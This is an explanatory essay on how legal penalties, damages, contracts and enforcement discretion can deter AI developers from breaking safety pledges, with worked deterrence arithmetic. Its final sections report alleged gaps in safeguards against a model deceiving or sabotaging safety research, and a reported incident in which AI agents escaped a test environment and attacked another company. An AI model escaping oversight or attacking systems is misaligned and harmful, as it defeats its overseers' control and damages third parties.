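However, a prosecutor would have to prove what a particular person did and knew, which is harder than showing that the company never ran a test. A manager can give a spoken order to skip the test, or let an overworked team run out of time. If the chance of proof falls from 5% for the company to 1% for the manager, much of the extra deterrence disappears. The law could make proof easier by requiring a named executive to sign a statement that the test took place. To hide the breach, the executive would then have to lie in writing or ask somebody else to.

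### Damages for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such cases, and proposes using punitive damages to charge developers earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm of a related kind, its developer would pay for that harm and for having risked a catastrophe.

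Suppose a release carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a developer with $10 billion to lose has an expected loss of only $10 million. Now suppose the same release has a 20% chance of causing a smaller, related incident. Adding about $5 billion in punitive damages to what the developer owes for that incident would raise its expected loss by the missing $990 million. The threat is credible because the developer can afford to pay $5 billion.

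The calculation fails if near misses are rare. If the chance of one were 2%, the damages would have to be about $50 billion, which the developer again could not pay. Weil accepts that the scheme would work poorly if decision-makers expected few near misses.

A developer might also prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. For instance, it could train a model to refuse the requests that usually cause embarrassing accidents but leave the model's most dangerous abilities untouched. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees this is a danger and proposes making the damages depend heavily on how far preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one. Courts would find that relationship very hard to estimate, and the developer would know far more about it than they would.

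Existing US law would not support the scheme because, according to Weil, it requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He wants strict liability, under which victims would have to prove the harm but not a lack of care. This would help with hidden breaches, because nobody would need to find out whether the developer had run the test. But a developer that kept its pledge could still be liable, so the incentive to keep pledges would be weaker than under a rule that exempted developers that kept them. And a developer that skipped a test would still owe nothing if no incident followed, however great the danger had been.

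Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a talk he gave in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026). This combination would make smaller claims more likely to be paid and leave punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

Even this combination does little about the race between labs. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil writes that pressure from another lab could cause the leading labs to move faster and take less care. He thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the lab that created the pressure liable for the harm its rivals then caused.

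## Legal limits on the size of the penalty

An authority can collect only what the law allows, even from a developer with $20 billion in the bank. For broken AI safety pledges, that is currently very little. The legislatures that turned pledges into legal duties set low maximum penalties, and older rules limit what a bolder legislature, a jury or a contract between rivals could impose.

### The statutory maximums

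| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can seek it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General only | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State Attorney General | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State Attorney General only | January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
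| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | State Attorney General, district attorneys, and some county and city attorneys | In force for decades |

The three state AI laws all penalise a large frontier developer that fails to follow its own framework, and they tie the penalty to the severity of the violation. The California provision, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, took effect at the start of 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The New York provision, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, adds the higher cap for repeat violations and gives private citizens no right to sue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* does the same, and National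 Law Review sets out its staggered dates.

An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), allowed penalties of up to $10 million. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that reduced the penalties, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). In Illinois, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said at the signing ceremony that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", but called it a beginning, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

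Congress could replace the state caps, but as of December 2, 2026, it had passed no comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The main attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year had been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

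### The running example against each cap

Even if detection were certain, a developer that paid a single $1 million fine for skipping the test would keep $999 million of its gain. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $50,000, or $150,000 for a repeat offender in New York or Illinois.

Illinois also requires an annual independent audit from 2028, which should make a skipped test harder to hide. But the penalty for skipping the audit has the same cap as the penalty for breaking the framework. A developer hiding a $1 billion breach could refuse the audit, pay $1 million, and leave the state to find the breach some other way. The missing audit would at least be visible and might prompt the Attorney General to investigate.

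The EU cap is much larger because it rises with the company's turnover. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, which is $1.2 billion for a developer with an assumed turnover of $40 billion. This is only a fifth more than the gain from the breach, so the breach would remain worthwhile unless the chance of paying the fine were above 83%. At a 5% chance, the expected penalty is $60 million. The developer would need a turnover of about $667 billion for the cap to reach the $20 billion break-even penalty.

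If the Commission can count the turnover of a whole corporate group, as it does for antitrust fines, the cap is more useful against a developer inside a large technology company. A group with $400 billion in turnover could owe $12 billion, enough to deter the breach if the chance of paying were above about 8%.

Turnover is a poor guide to what a young company has to gain, though. A start-up with billions from investors and almost no sales would face a maximum fine of €15 million in Europe. In the three American states, its revenue might be too low for it to face any penalty for breaking its framework.

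The EU rules deal better with obstruction. The Commission can impose the same 3% fine on a developer that gives it misleading information or refuses access to a model for evaluation, so the developer can't get a smaller fine by keeping inspectors out, as it might in Illinois.

### What counts as one violation

The Attorney General could multiply a small cap by arguing that the developer committed many violations. Suppose the developer released ten versions of the model without the promised test, kept the model on sale for a year, and had ten million customers. The maximum penalty depends on whether the court counts a violation for each version, each day, or each customer.

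| What the court counts | Number | SB 53 | New York and Illinois | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skipped test | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $2,500 |
| Versions released | 10 | $10 million | $28 million | $25,000 |
| Days on sale | 365 | $365 million | $1.09 billion | $912,500 |
| Customers | 10 million | $10 trillion | $30 trillion | $25 billion |

The New York and Illinois figures are based on the assumption that the $3 million cap applies to every violation after the first, even when the state sues over all of them at once. A developer would argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it is committed after a court has penalised the first.

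Counting violations by day produces a total penalty that is at best close to the gain from the breach. In New York or Illinois, the penalties for a year of daily violations would deter the breach only if the developer had at least a 91% chance of paying them. Counting by customer under the AI laws produces totals so large that no court would impose them. The law with the smallest cap gives the most usable total, because eight million violations at $2,500 each come to $20 billion.

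The penalty sections of the three AI laws refer to a failure to comply with the framework and do not mention days, models or customers. In Illinois, a developer would have a good argument against daily counting, because another part of the same act sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file a required disclosure. Legislators could have written a daily penalty for broken frameworks too.

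California courts sometimes count violations by the number of people affected. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person to whom the sellers had made false claims. The case fell under the false advertising law, which also has a $2,500 cap. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications.

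This method works much better against false statements than against skipped tests. A developer that falsely told ten million customers it had tested the model arguably misled all of them. If it instead promised the test in a framework that few customers read, then skipped the test without telling anyone, the prosecutor would have far fewer violations to count. The developer would also argue that SB 53 sets a specific penalty for breaking a framework, and that a district attorney cannot avoid that penalty by using a more general law.

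### Daily penalties in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would settle part of the problem of how to count violations. It would require large developers to comply with their own frameworks and would set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

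If the skipped test counted as one violation that continued until the developer ran it, the penalty would take 1,000 days to match the $1 billion gain. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty would take 20,000 days, or about 55 years, to match it. A long-running breach, such as lax security around model weights, would build up a larger penalty than a single missed test, but the total would still be too small to deter a developer unless it committed many violations at once.

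The bill would be harsher on developers that defied an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and violations would cost up to $10 million a day. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary renewed it. A developer that ignored both for their full length could owe $1.35 billion. If it stood to gain $1 billion, deterring it would require at least a 74% chance that it would have to pay. Wilful violations would also be crimes.

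As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. On November 19 Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by December 1. A penalty of $1 million a day is higher than any of the state caps, but still well below the amount needed for deterrence in the running example.

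### The Excessive Fines Clause

If a US legislature wrote a $20 billion penalty into a statute, a developer could challenge it under the Eighth Amendment, which prohibits excessive fines. The Supreme Court held in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that this prohibition applies to the states as well as the federal government. The Court has not decided whether it protects companies, although the Colorado Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that it does.

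The leading case is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash that was lawfully his but that he had illegally failed to declare. The government wanted all of it. The Court held that a fine is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. It ruled that taking the whole sum was grossly disproportional, given that he had caused little harm and that the fine under the federal sentencing guidelines was at most $5,000.

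A developer fined $20 billion would make the same comparison, arguing that nobody was hurt and that California penalizes a broken framework by up to $1 million. The government would answer that the test protects against a catastrophe and that, as the Court also said in *Bajakajian*, courts should leave the scale of punishment mainly to legislatures.

Some judges have accepted very large multiples of the loss on that ground. In *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology* (2021), a federal appeals court upheld $1.18 million in penalties and damages against a medical practice whose false claims had cost the government $755.54. The practice had submitted 214 false claims, and Congress had set a minimum penalty for each. The court considered the money lost but also stressed the need to deter fraud.

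The constitutional test has no settled rule for weighing low odds of detection. A court can consider them indirectly, as part of the argument for deterrence, and they would carry most weight if the legislature had relied on them when it set the penalty. A statute could record, for example, that inspectors expect to prove only one breach in twenty. A judge would have much less basis for approving a $20 billion fine under a vaguer statute.

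Courts may also be more likely to uphold daily penalties than one huge fine. The Colorado case concerned a company that owed $841,200 in daily fines for going without compulsory insurance for its workers. The court said judges should ask whether each day's fine was excessive, instead of looking at the total. A developer could find it hard to show that $1 million is grossly disproportional for one day of running an untested frontier model, even if the total were far larger.

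### Punitive damages

Private plaintiffs may ask a jury for punitive damages on top of compensation. The Excessive Fines Clause does not limit these awards when the government has no share in them, but the Constitution's guarantee of due process does. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), BMW had sold a repainted car as new, and an Alabama court awarded the buyer $4,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court found the punitive award grossly excessive and told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct.

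SB 53's cap would therefore also count against a large jury award, as would the usual limit on the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. It added that where compensation is already substantial, due process may allow a ratio of no more than one to one.

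At a 5% chance of detection, the required twentyfold payment means a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages of nineteen to one. A nine-to-one ratio makes the total ten times the harm, which deters cheating only if the chance of detection is at least 10%. Suppose a rival lost $400 million because it delayed its own release to run the promised tests, while the cheat gained $1 billion. At nine to one, the cheat would owe $4 billion in total, and the chance of detection would need to be at least 25%. At one to one, it would owe $800 million and still profit even if detection were certain.

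The same limit affects Weil's plan to punish near misses. The earlier example needed about $5 billion in punitive damages for a small incident. At a ratio of nine to one, that incident would have to cause more than $550 million of harm to justify that award.

Among the American limits, the one on punitive damages is clearest about whether a low chance of detection can justify a larger award. In *Gore*, the US Supreme Court said that a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages may be justified when "the injury is hard to detect". But in *State Farm*, the Utah Supreme Court had defended the award partly because the insurer would be punished in at most one in every 50,000 cases, and the US Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm to the plaintiffs, the Campbells. Together, the decisions seem to allow a somewhat larger award for a well-hidden wrong, but they do not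 let a jury divide the harm by the chance of detection, as the economic formula requires.

A plaintiff could instead point to the harm the developer had risked. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court allowed $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. However, it held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and most of the people an untested model endangers would not be part of the lawsuit. If the model causes no harm, no one has a claim for personal injury or property damage to which a jury could add punitive damages.

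### Proportionality in the EU

Under Article 101, fines must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, along with any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. It must also hear the developer before deciding. It can fine only intentional or negligent infringements, which gives some protection to an honest developer that reasonably misread an unclear rule. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

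European judges have been fairly receptive to deterrence as a reason for higher fines. In *Musique Diffusion française* (1983), an antitrust case, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could raise its fines when a type of infringement remained common because it was profitable. The Commission's 2006 guidelines on antitrust fines go further, allowing it to set a fine above the infringer's gain when it can estimate that gain.

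Neither Article 101 nor those guidelines requires the Commission to divide the gain by the chance of detection. The Commission might still treat concealment as a sign of gravity, which would be a reasonable ground for a larger fine. But for a developer with $40 billion in turnover, the 3% cap would limit the fine to $1.2 billion, well below the point at which proportionality would limit it.

### Contracts between rivals

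No statute caps the amount when two rival developers agree that either will pay the other $20 billion for skipping a promised safety test. But courts in the United States and England refuse to enforce agreed sums that they regard as penalties.

The usual American version of the rule is in section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law. Companies may fix damages in advance, but only at an amount that is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. If the wronged rival lost $400 million, the agreed $20 billion is fifty times its loss. A court would probably strike out the clause and leave the rival to prove its actual loss. With a 5% chance of detection, the cheat's expected payment would then fall from $1 billion to $20 million.

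The words about difficulty of proof concern the size of the loss, not the chance that anybody discovers the breach. They would help a rival that had clearly lost between $300 million and $1 billion but could not prove exactly how much. They would not obviously help it multiply that sum by twenty to account for the low chance of detection. Punitive damages are no substitute, because American courts generally refuse them for breach of contract unless the conduct was also a separate wrong such as fraud. Sending a rival a forged test report might meet that condition.

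English law has been more permissive since *Cavendish Square Holding v. Makdessi* (2015). Talal El Makdessi had sold a large stake in his advertising business and promised not to compete with it. If he broke that promise, he would lose later instalments of the price and have to sell his remaining shares cheaply. The UK Supreme Court enforced those terms. It asked whether the consequence was out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the promise kept, which can go beyond compensation for a loss.

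In the parking case *ParkingEye v. Beavis*, a driver who overstayed in a free car park had to pay £85, even though the operator had lost nothing directly, because the operator had a legitimate interest in deterring overstays. Two frontier developers could make a similar argument with more at stake, since each wants to avoid losing a race to a cheat and to avoid a disaster that would hurt them both. Under the leading judgment, courts should also start from a strong presumption in favour of terms negotiated by well-advised parties with similar bargaining power, and these companies fit that description well.

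But the court also said nobody has a proper interest in simply punishing the other side. A rival asking for $20 billion would have to show that breaches are so hard to detect that a smaller sum could not protect its interest. That argument follows naturally from the *Makdessi* test and is stronger than any available under section 356. The decision did not approve a multiplier for low detection odds, however, and a sum fifty times the loss would be very hard to justify under the test.

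The developers could try to word the contract so that the penalty rule doesn't apply. In England, the rule covers only what a party owes for breaking a promise. The contract might therefore allow either developer to skip the test for a $20 billion fee, so that skipping it would not be a breach. But judges look at the substance of such clauses, and a fee that nobody would ever choose to pay looks very much like a penalty. The contract would also have to cover a developer that skips the test and conceals it, and the penalty rule would apply to that provision.

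Choosing another country's law may work better. French courts enforce contractual penalties but can reduce those that are manifestly excessive. Under Germany's Commercial Code, courts do not have their ordinary power to reduce a penalty that a business promised in the course of trade. They can still use the general duty of good faith to cut an extreme one. The winner would then have to collect wherever the loser keeps its assets. If those assets are in the United States, the loser could ask an American court to refuse enforcement on public policy grounds.

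### Surrender of profits

These rules restrict penalties, but a court can also order a company to give up what it gained by breaking the law. Such an order is easier to defend as proportionate because it leaves the company no worse off than if it had complied.

Making a developer surrender its profits cannot deter a hidden breach by itself, because it takes back only what the developer gained. If a breach earns $1 billion and has a 5% chance of being proved, the developer keeps the money 95% of the time, and its average profit is $950 million. Only certain detection would remove the incentive. Surrender of profits is still useful alongside a fine, because it stops a developer from treating a small fine as the price of a profitable breach.

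The power is not always available. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Trade Commission's main power to seek court injunctions does not let it recover money. Rivals with a contract may have another route under Section 39 of the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, which would let the wronged party claim the profits from a deliberate breach when ordinary damages give inadequate protection. In the example, that would raise the claim from $400 million to $1 billion without a penalty clause.

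### Withdrawal and other orders

An authority can also take the model off the market. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where that is necessary and appropriate. Unlike a fine, a withdrawal removes the danger, and it penalizes even a developer that has no cash.

The deterrent effect of a withdrawal order depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the untested model earns $500 million in profit each month. A forty-month withdrawal would cost the developer $20 billion, but it would probably have replaced the model long before then. An order meant to remove a risk should also end once the risk is gone. If the developer could run the missing test in six weeks, the withdrawal would cost it $750 million, less than it gained by skipping the test. With the maximum fine of $1.2 billion, the total penalty would be $1.95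 billion, which deters the breach if the chance of paying it is above about 51%.

A developer might also ignore the request and keep selling the model. Article 101 allows another fine of up to 3% for that, but at $500 million a month, sales would cover a $1.2 billion fine in less than three months. The Commission would have to keep imposing fines to make refusal unprofitable.

Deleting the model would be more severe, because the developer would have to train a replacement. The Federal Trade Commission has obtained settlements that require this on a smaller scale. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum, accused of misleading its users, agreed to delete facial recognition models built with their photos. Deletion fits a case like that, where the company should never have had the data. It is harder to justify when a developer trained its model lawfully but then skipped a test, unless the test is later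 run and shows that the model is too dangerous to keep.

Governments can also refuse to buy from a developer. In the United States, agencies can bar a company from federal contracts, usually for up to three years. The procurement rules allow this only to protect the government, not to punish the company, so an agency could not extend the ban just because the breach had been hard to detect.

Inspection orders avoid most of these problems because they raise the chance of detection instead of the size of the penalty. A settlement might require a developer that had hidden one breach to keep signed test logs and admit an outside monitor for five years. If that raised p from 5% to 50%, the break-even penalty for the next $1 billion breach would fall from $20 billion to $2 billion. The EU's maximum penalty of $1.2 billion would still be too small for the developer in the example unless the monitor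 caught at least five breaches in six.

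## Why authorities hold back from the heaviest penalties

Even when the law allows a $20 billion penalty and the developer can pay it, somebody still has to be willing to impose it. English juries in the eighteenth century often avoided convictions that carried the heaviest penalty. Stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was punishable by death, so some juries found the thief guilty but valued the goods at 39 shillings, which led to a lighter sentence.

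Those juries lowered r, the chance in the running example that a proven offence brings the full penalty. So far, r has been 100% in the example. An attorney general who settles for less, or a judge who cuts the amount, also lowers r.

### Heavier penalties and stronger proof

In Becker's model, a government chooses the chance of detection and the size of the penalty separately. Andreoni's *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991) showed that the government cannot set one independently of the other if courts convict only when they have no reasonable doubt. The harsher the penalty, the worse it is to impose it on an innocent person, so judges and juries want to be surer before they convict. Higher penalties therefore make convictions rarer, and setting every penalty at the maximum may even encourage crime.

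A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose the court thinks that letting a guilty developer off does harm A, and that wrongly imposing the penalty does harm equal to F. If the evidence makes guilt likely with probability g, the court should find against the developer only if g × A is greater than (1 − g) × F. That means g must exceed

F/(F + A).

If A is $2 billion, the court needs to be this sure:

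| Penalty | Certainty the court needs |
|---|---|
| $2 billion | 50% |
| $8 billion | 80% |
| $20 billion | 91% |
| $80 billion | 98% |

A court that is 85% sure the developer skipped the test would impose a penalty of $8 billion but not $20 billion. This result depends heavily on A, the harm of letting a guilty developer off. If the court put A at $20 billion, because the next untested model might cause a disaster, it would need to be only 50% sure to impose the $20 billion penalty.

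A court that demands stronger proof lowers p, and a regulator that proves a breach but then seeks a smaller penalty lowers r. Either one reduces the expected penalty, because the formula multiplies p and r.

Psychologists have tested the idea on mock jurors, with mixed results. Neil Vidmar (1972) found that more than half of participants acquitted when the only alternative was a first-degree murder conviction, while far fewer did when they could choose a lesser charge. Norbert Kerr (1978) found that mock jurors convicted less often when the prescribed penalty was harsher, but Jonathan Freedman and colleagues (1994) found no effect of severity. The mock jurors also knew that nobody would go to prison, so they may have responded differently to severe penalties than real jurors would.

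Real juries provide better evidence. Anna Bindler and Randi Hjalmarsson (2018) studied eighteenth- and nineteenth-century trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. When Parliament abolished the death penalty for an offence, juries became more willing to convict people of it.

A jury may not feel the same reluctance about fining a company. American courts decide most civil penalty cases by whether a breach more likely than not occurred, and that standard doesn't formally change with the size of the fine. For frontier developers, the reluctance of prosecutors and regulators probably matters more than that of juries.

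### The running example with a reluctant authority

Suppose the authority would impose the $20 billion penalty in only a quarter of proven cases. With r at 25%, the expected penalty falls from $1 billion to $250 million, and the break-even penalty rises from $20 billion to $80 billion. But an authority that hesitates to impose $20 billion will probably hesitate more over $80 billion. This table uses invented values of r, with p at 5%:

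| Penalty | Chance of imposing it (r) | Expected penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 80% | $200 million | 25% |
| $10 billion | 60% | $300 million | 17% |
| $20 billion | 25% | $250 million | 20% |
| $80 billion | 5% | $200 million | 25% |

Raising the stated penalty from $20 billion to $80 billion makes cheating more attractive, because the penalty quadruples but r falls by a factor of five. With this authority, none of the stated penalties in the table deters a breach that has a 5% chance of detection. Even with the most effective one, $10 billion, the developer gains $700 million on average by cheating.

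In the table, the authority is assumed to collect nothing unless it imposes the full amount. If it instead settled for $1 billion in the other three-quarters of cases, the $20 billion penalty would have an expected value of about $288 million, which is still far too little.

Deterrence depends on what developers believe r to be, so the penalty for the first proven breach would have a large effect on later ones. If the authority settled that case for $1 billion, every other developer would conclude that it was unlikely to impose the full $20 billion.

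### Fear of punishing the innocent

Caution about wrongful convictions can help deterrence. Matteo Rizzolli and Luca Stanca (2012) ran an experiment in which participants decided whether to steal from each other, knowing how often the system made errors. Wrongful convictions weakened deterrence more than wrongful acquittals did, which fits Stigler's warning about convicting innocent people.

*How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* (Rasmusen, 1995) models the harm from crime, the cost of careful courts and the cost of false convictions. As the harm increases, the best penalty and the best level of care sometimes both jump instead of rising smoothly. A legislature worried about very dangerous breaches might therefore do better to move straight from modest fines after simple hearings to heavy fines after very thorough ones.

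A thorough hearing on a skipped safety test would need experts who could reconstruct which tests staff ran and on which version of the model. If the agency cannot afford such a hearing, it has good reason not to seek a $20 billion penalty.

### Arthur Andersen and the harm to bystanders

By the time an authority proves a breach, a penalty can no longer prevent it. The benefit of deterring other developers later is uncertain, while the penalty may harm employees and customers immediately.

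American prosecutors often cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. They indicted it in March 2002 for obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed after an accounting scandal. A jury convicted the firm in June. The court fined it only $500,000, but clients had been leaving since the indictment, and a convicted firm could not audit public companies. Andersen, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, stopped doing so by the end of August. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong.

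The fine was tiny, but together with the loss of clients it destroyed the business. Fining a frontier developer might likewise cause customers and researchers to leave, and the authority could not control how many left.

After the Andersen case, prosecutors relied much more on deferred prosecution agreements. Under these agreements, the prosecutor files charges but puts the case on hold while the company pays a penalty and carries out reforms, sometimes under an outside monitor. If the company keeps to the agreement, the prosecutor drops the charges. This makes it more likely that the company pays something, but the penalty is smaller.

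Such an agreement is itself a pledge that a company can break. Boeing signed one in 2021 over misleading regulators about the 737 MAX, the aircraft involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had breached it. The following year the department made another deal that spared Boeing a conviction, and a judge dismissed the case. AI developers watching this case would not conclude that a second breach brings the heaviest penalty.

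Gabriel Markoff disputes the fear behind these agreements, that a conviction will destroy a company, in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013). He looked at publicly traded companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Andersen was unusual because its business depended on trust in its audits and it needed permission to audit public companies.

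Markoff's result may be skewed because prosecutors may have convicted only the companies they expected to survive. Still, the result suggests that prosecutors could convict companies more often than they do. A frontier developer doesn't need an audit licence, and its customers care mainly about how well the model works. But it could lose its researchers to a rival more easily than a manufacturer could lose its factories, so it may be more fragile than most of the companies Markoff studied.

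Authorities can also make a heavy penalty less harmful to bystanders. In 1981 the law professor John Coffee proposed an "equity fine", under which a convicted company issues new shares to a public fund instead of paying cash. The start-up in the earlier example was valued at $200 billion but had only $10 billion in spare cash. If it issued shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, it would hand over $20 billion of value without laying anyone off. The fund should sell the shares fairly soon, or the government will profit from the developer's next hasty release. However, if the proved breach halves the valuation, the same shares will bring in only $10 billion.

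### Dependence on the company

In 2012 the bank HSBC paid $1.9 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement after failing to stop drug cartels from laundering money. Republican congressional staff later reported that Justice Department leaders, concerned about the financial system, had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank. Eric Holder, then Attorney General, told senators in 2013 that the size of some banks made it difficult to prosecute them.

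Some frontier developers are becoming important to public finances too. AI-related venture capital in California totaled $366 billion in 2026, and half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). According to budget projections, this money helped move the state from a deficit of several billion dollars to a surplus. A state attorney general who ruined either company would therefore damage the state's budget.

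The authority also has reason to hesitate when companies and hospitals have built their work around a model, especially before ordering the model off the market. Skipping a test helps a developer grow quickly, and that growth can further protect it from heavy penalties.

### Rivalry between countries

An official who believes that the United States and China are in an AI race may think that a ruinous fine on a domestic developer would help the other country. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump has opposed slowing AI development and in 2025 signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. A federal agency under such a president is unlikely to seek the maximum penalty.

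Foreign governments may also protect their companies. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, the social network that had merged with xAI, €120 million under the EU's Digital Services Act. The fine did not concern AI safety and was small under a law that allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Senior American officials denounced it as an attack on American companies, and later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the law, from entering the country. Nobody can say whether the Commission would have imposed a larger fine without the prospect of American opposition. But it now knows that fining an American AI developer fifty times as much could start a dispute extending well beyond AI.

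### When one government catches another

Agreements between states usually have no court that can impose a penalty. Fred Iklé, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, argued in *After Detection—What?* (1961) that arms control negotiators were debating how to inspect each other's weapons but neglecting what would happen after an inspector found a violation. If a government considering a breach expects the other side only to protest, even certain detection will not deter it.

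Iklé saw several reasons why the injured government might do little. The evidence may be ambiguous enough for that government to ignore the breach. Rearming costs money and may be unpopular with voters, and the anger of other countries soon fades.

Later events largely support him. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet Union admitted the violation only in 1989, and the United States stayed in the treaty throughout. In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had broken the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The American withdrawal five years later freed both countries to build such missiles.

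An agreement to limit AI training would have the same difficulty. Suppose two governments agree to cap the size of training runs and one catches the other exceeding the cap. The injured government can resume its own large training runs, but that would destroy the limit it wanted. It could impose trade sanctions, but those would also hurt its own companies. For a modest breach, it may prefer to complain privately and keep the agreement alive. The violator can predict this, so it may commit a series of modest breaches.

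This is a good reason to agree on the response before anyone signs. The treaty could say, for example, that a proved breach entitles the other side to a set amount of extra training or to permanent inspectors at the data centre. Either response is easier to carry out than abandoning the treaty.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first test of SB 53

So far, authorities have had few occasions to penalise a frontier developer for breaking its own framework. The first prominent one came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it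 violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI denied breaking its framework or SB 53. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability. OpenAI also conceded that the framework was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model.

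The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was unambiguous.

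The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has not announced a penalty over the release. Officials may have agreed with OpenAI's reading, or thought that a court would, so their silence doesn't show that they were timid. But a heavy penalty makes the authority's job harder in a dispute like this. A judge might order a company to pay $1 million for misreading its own ambiguous document, but would need to be far more confident about what the document meant before ordering it to pay $20 billion.

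### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a much more visible event. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The suit was the first by a state over these cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

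California's main accusation is that OpenAI deceived the public about its safeguards. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately removed protections during these experiments and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies.

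One legal claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a considerable number of people.

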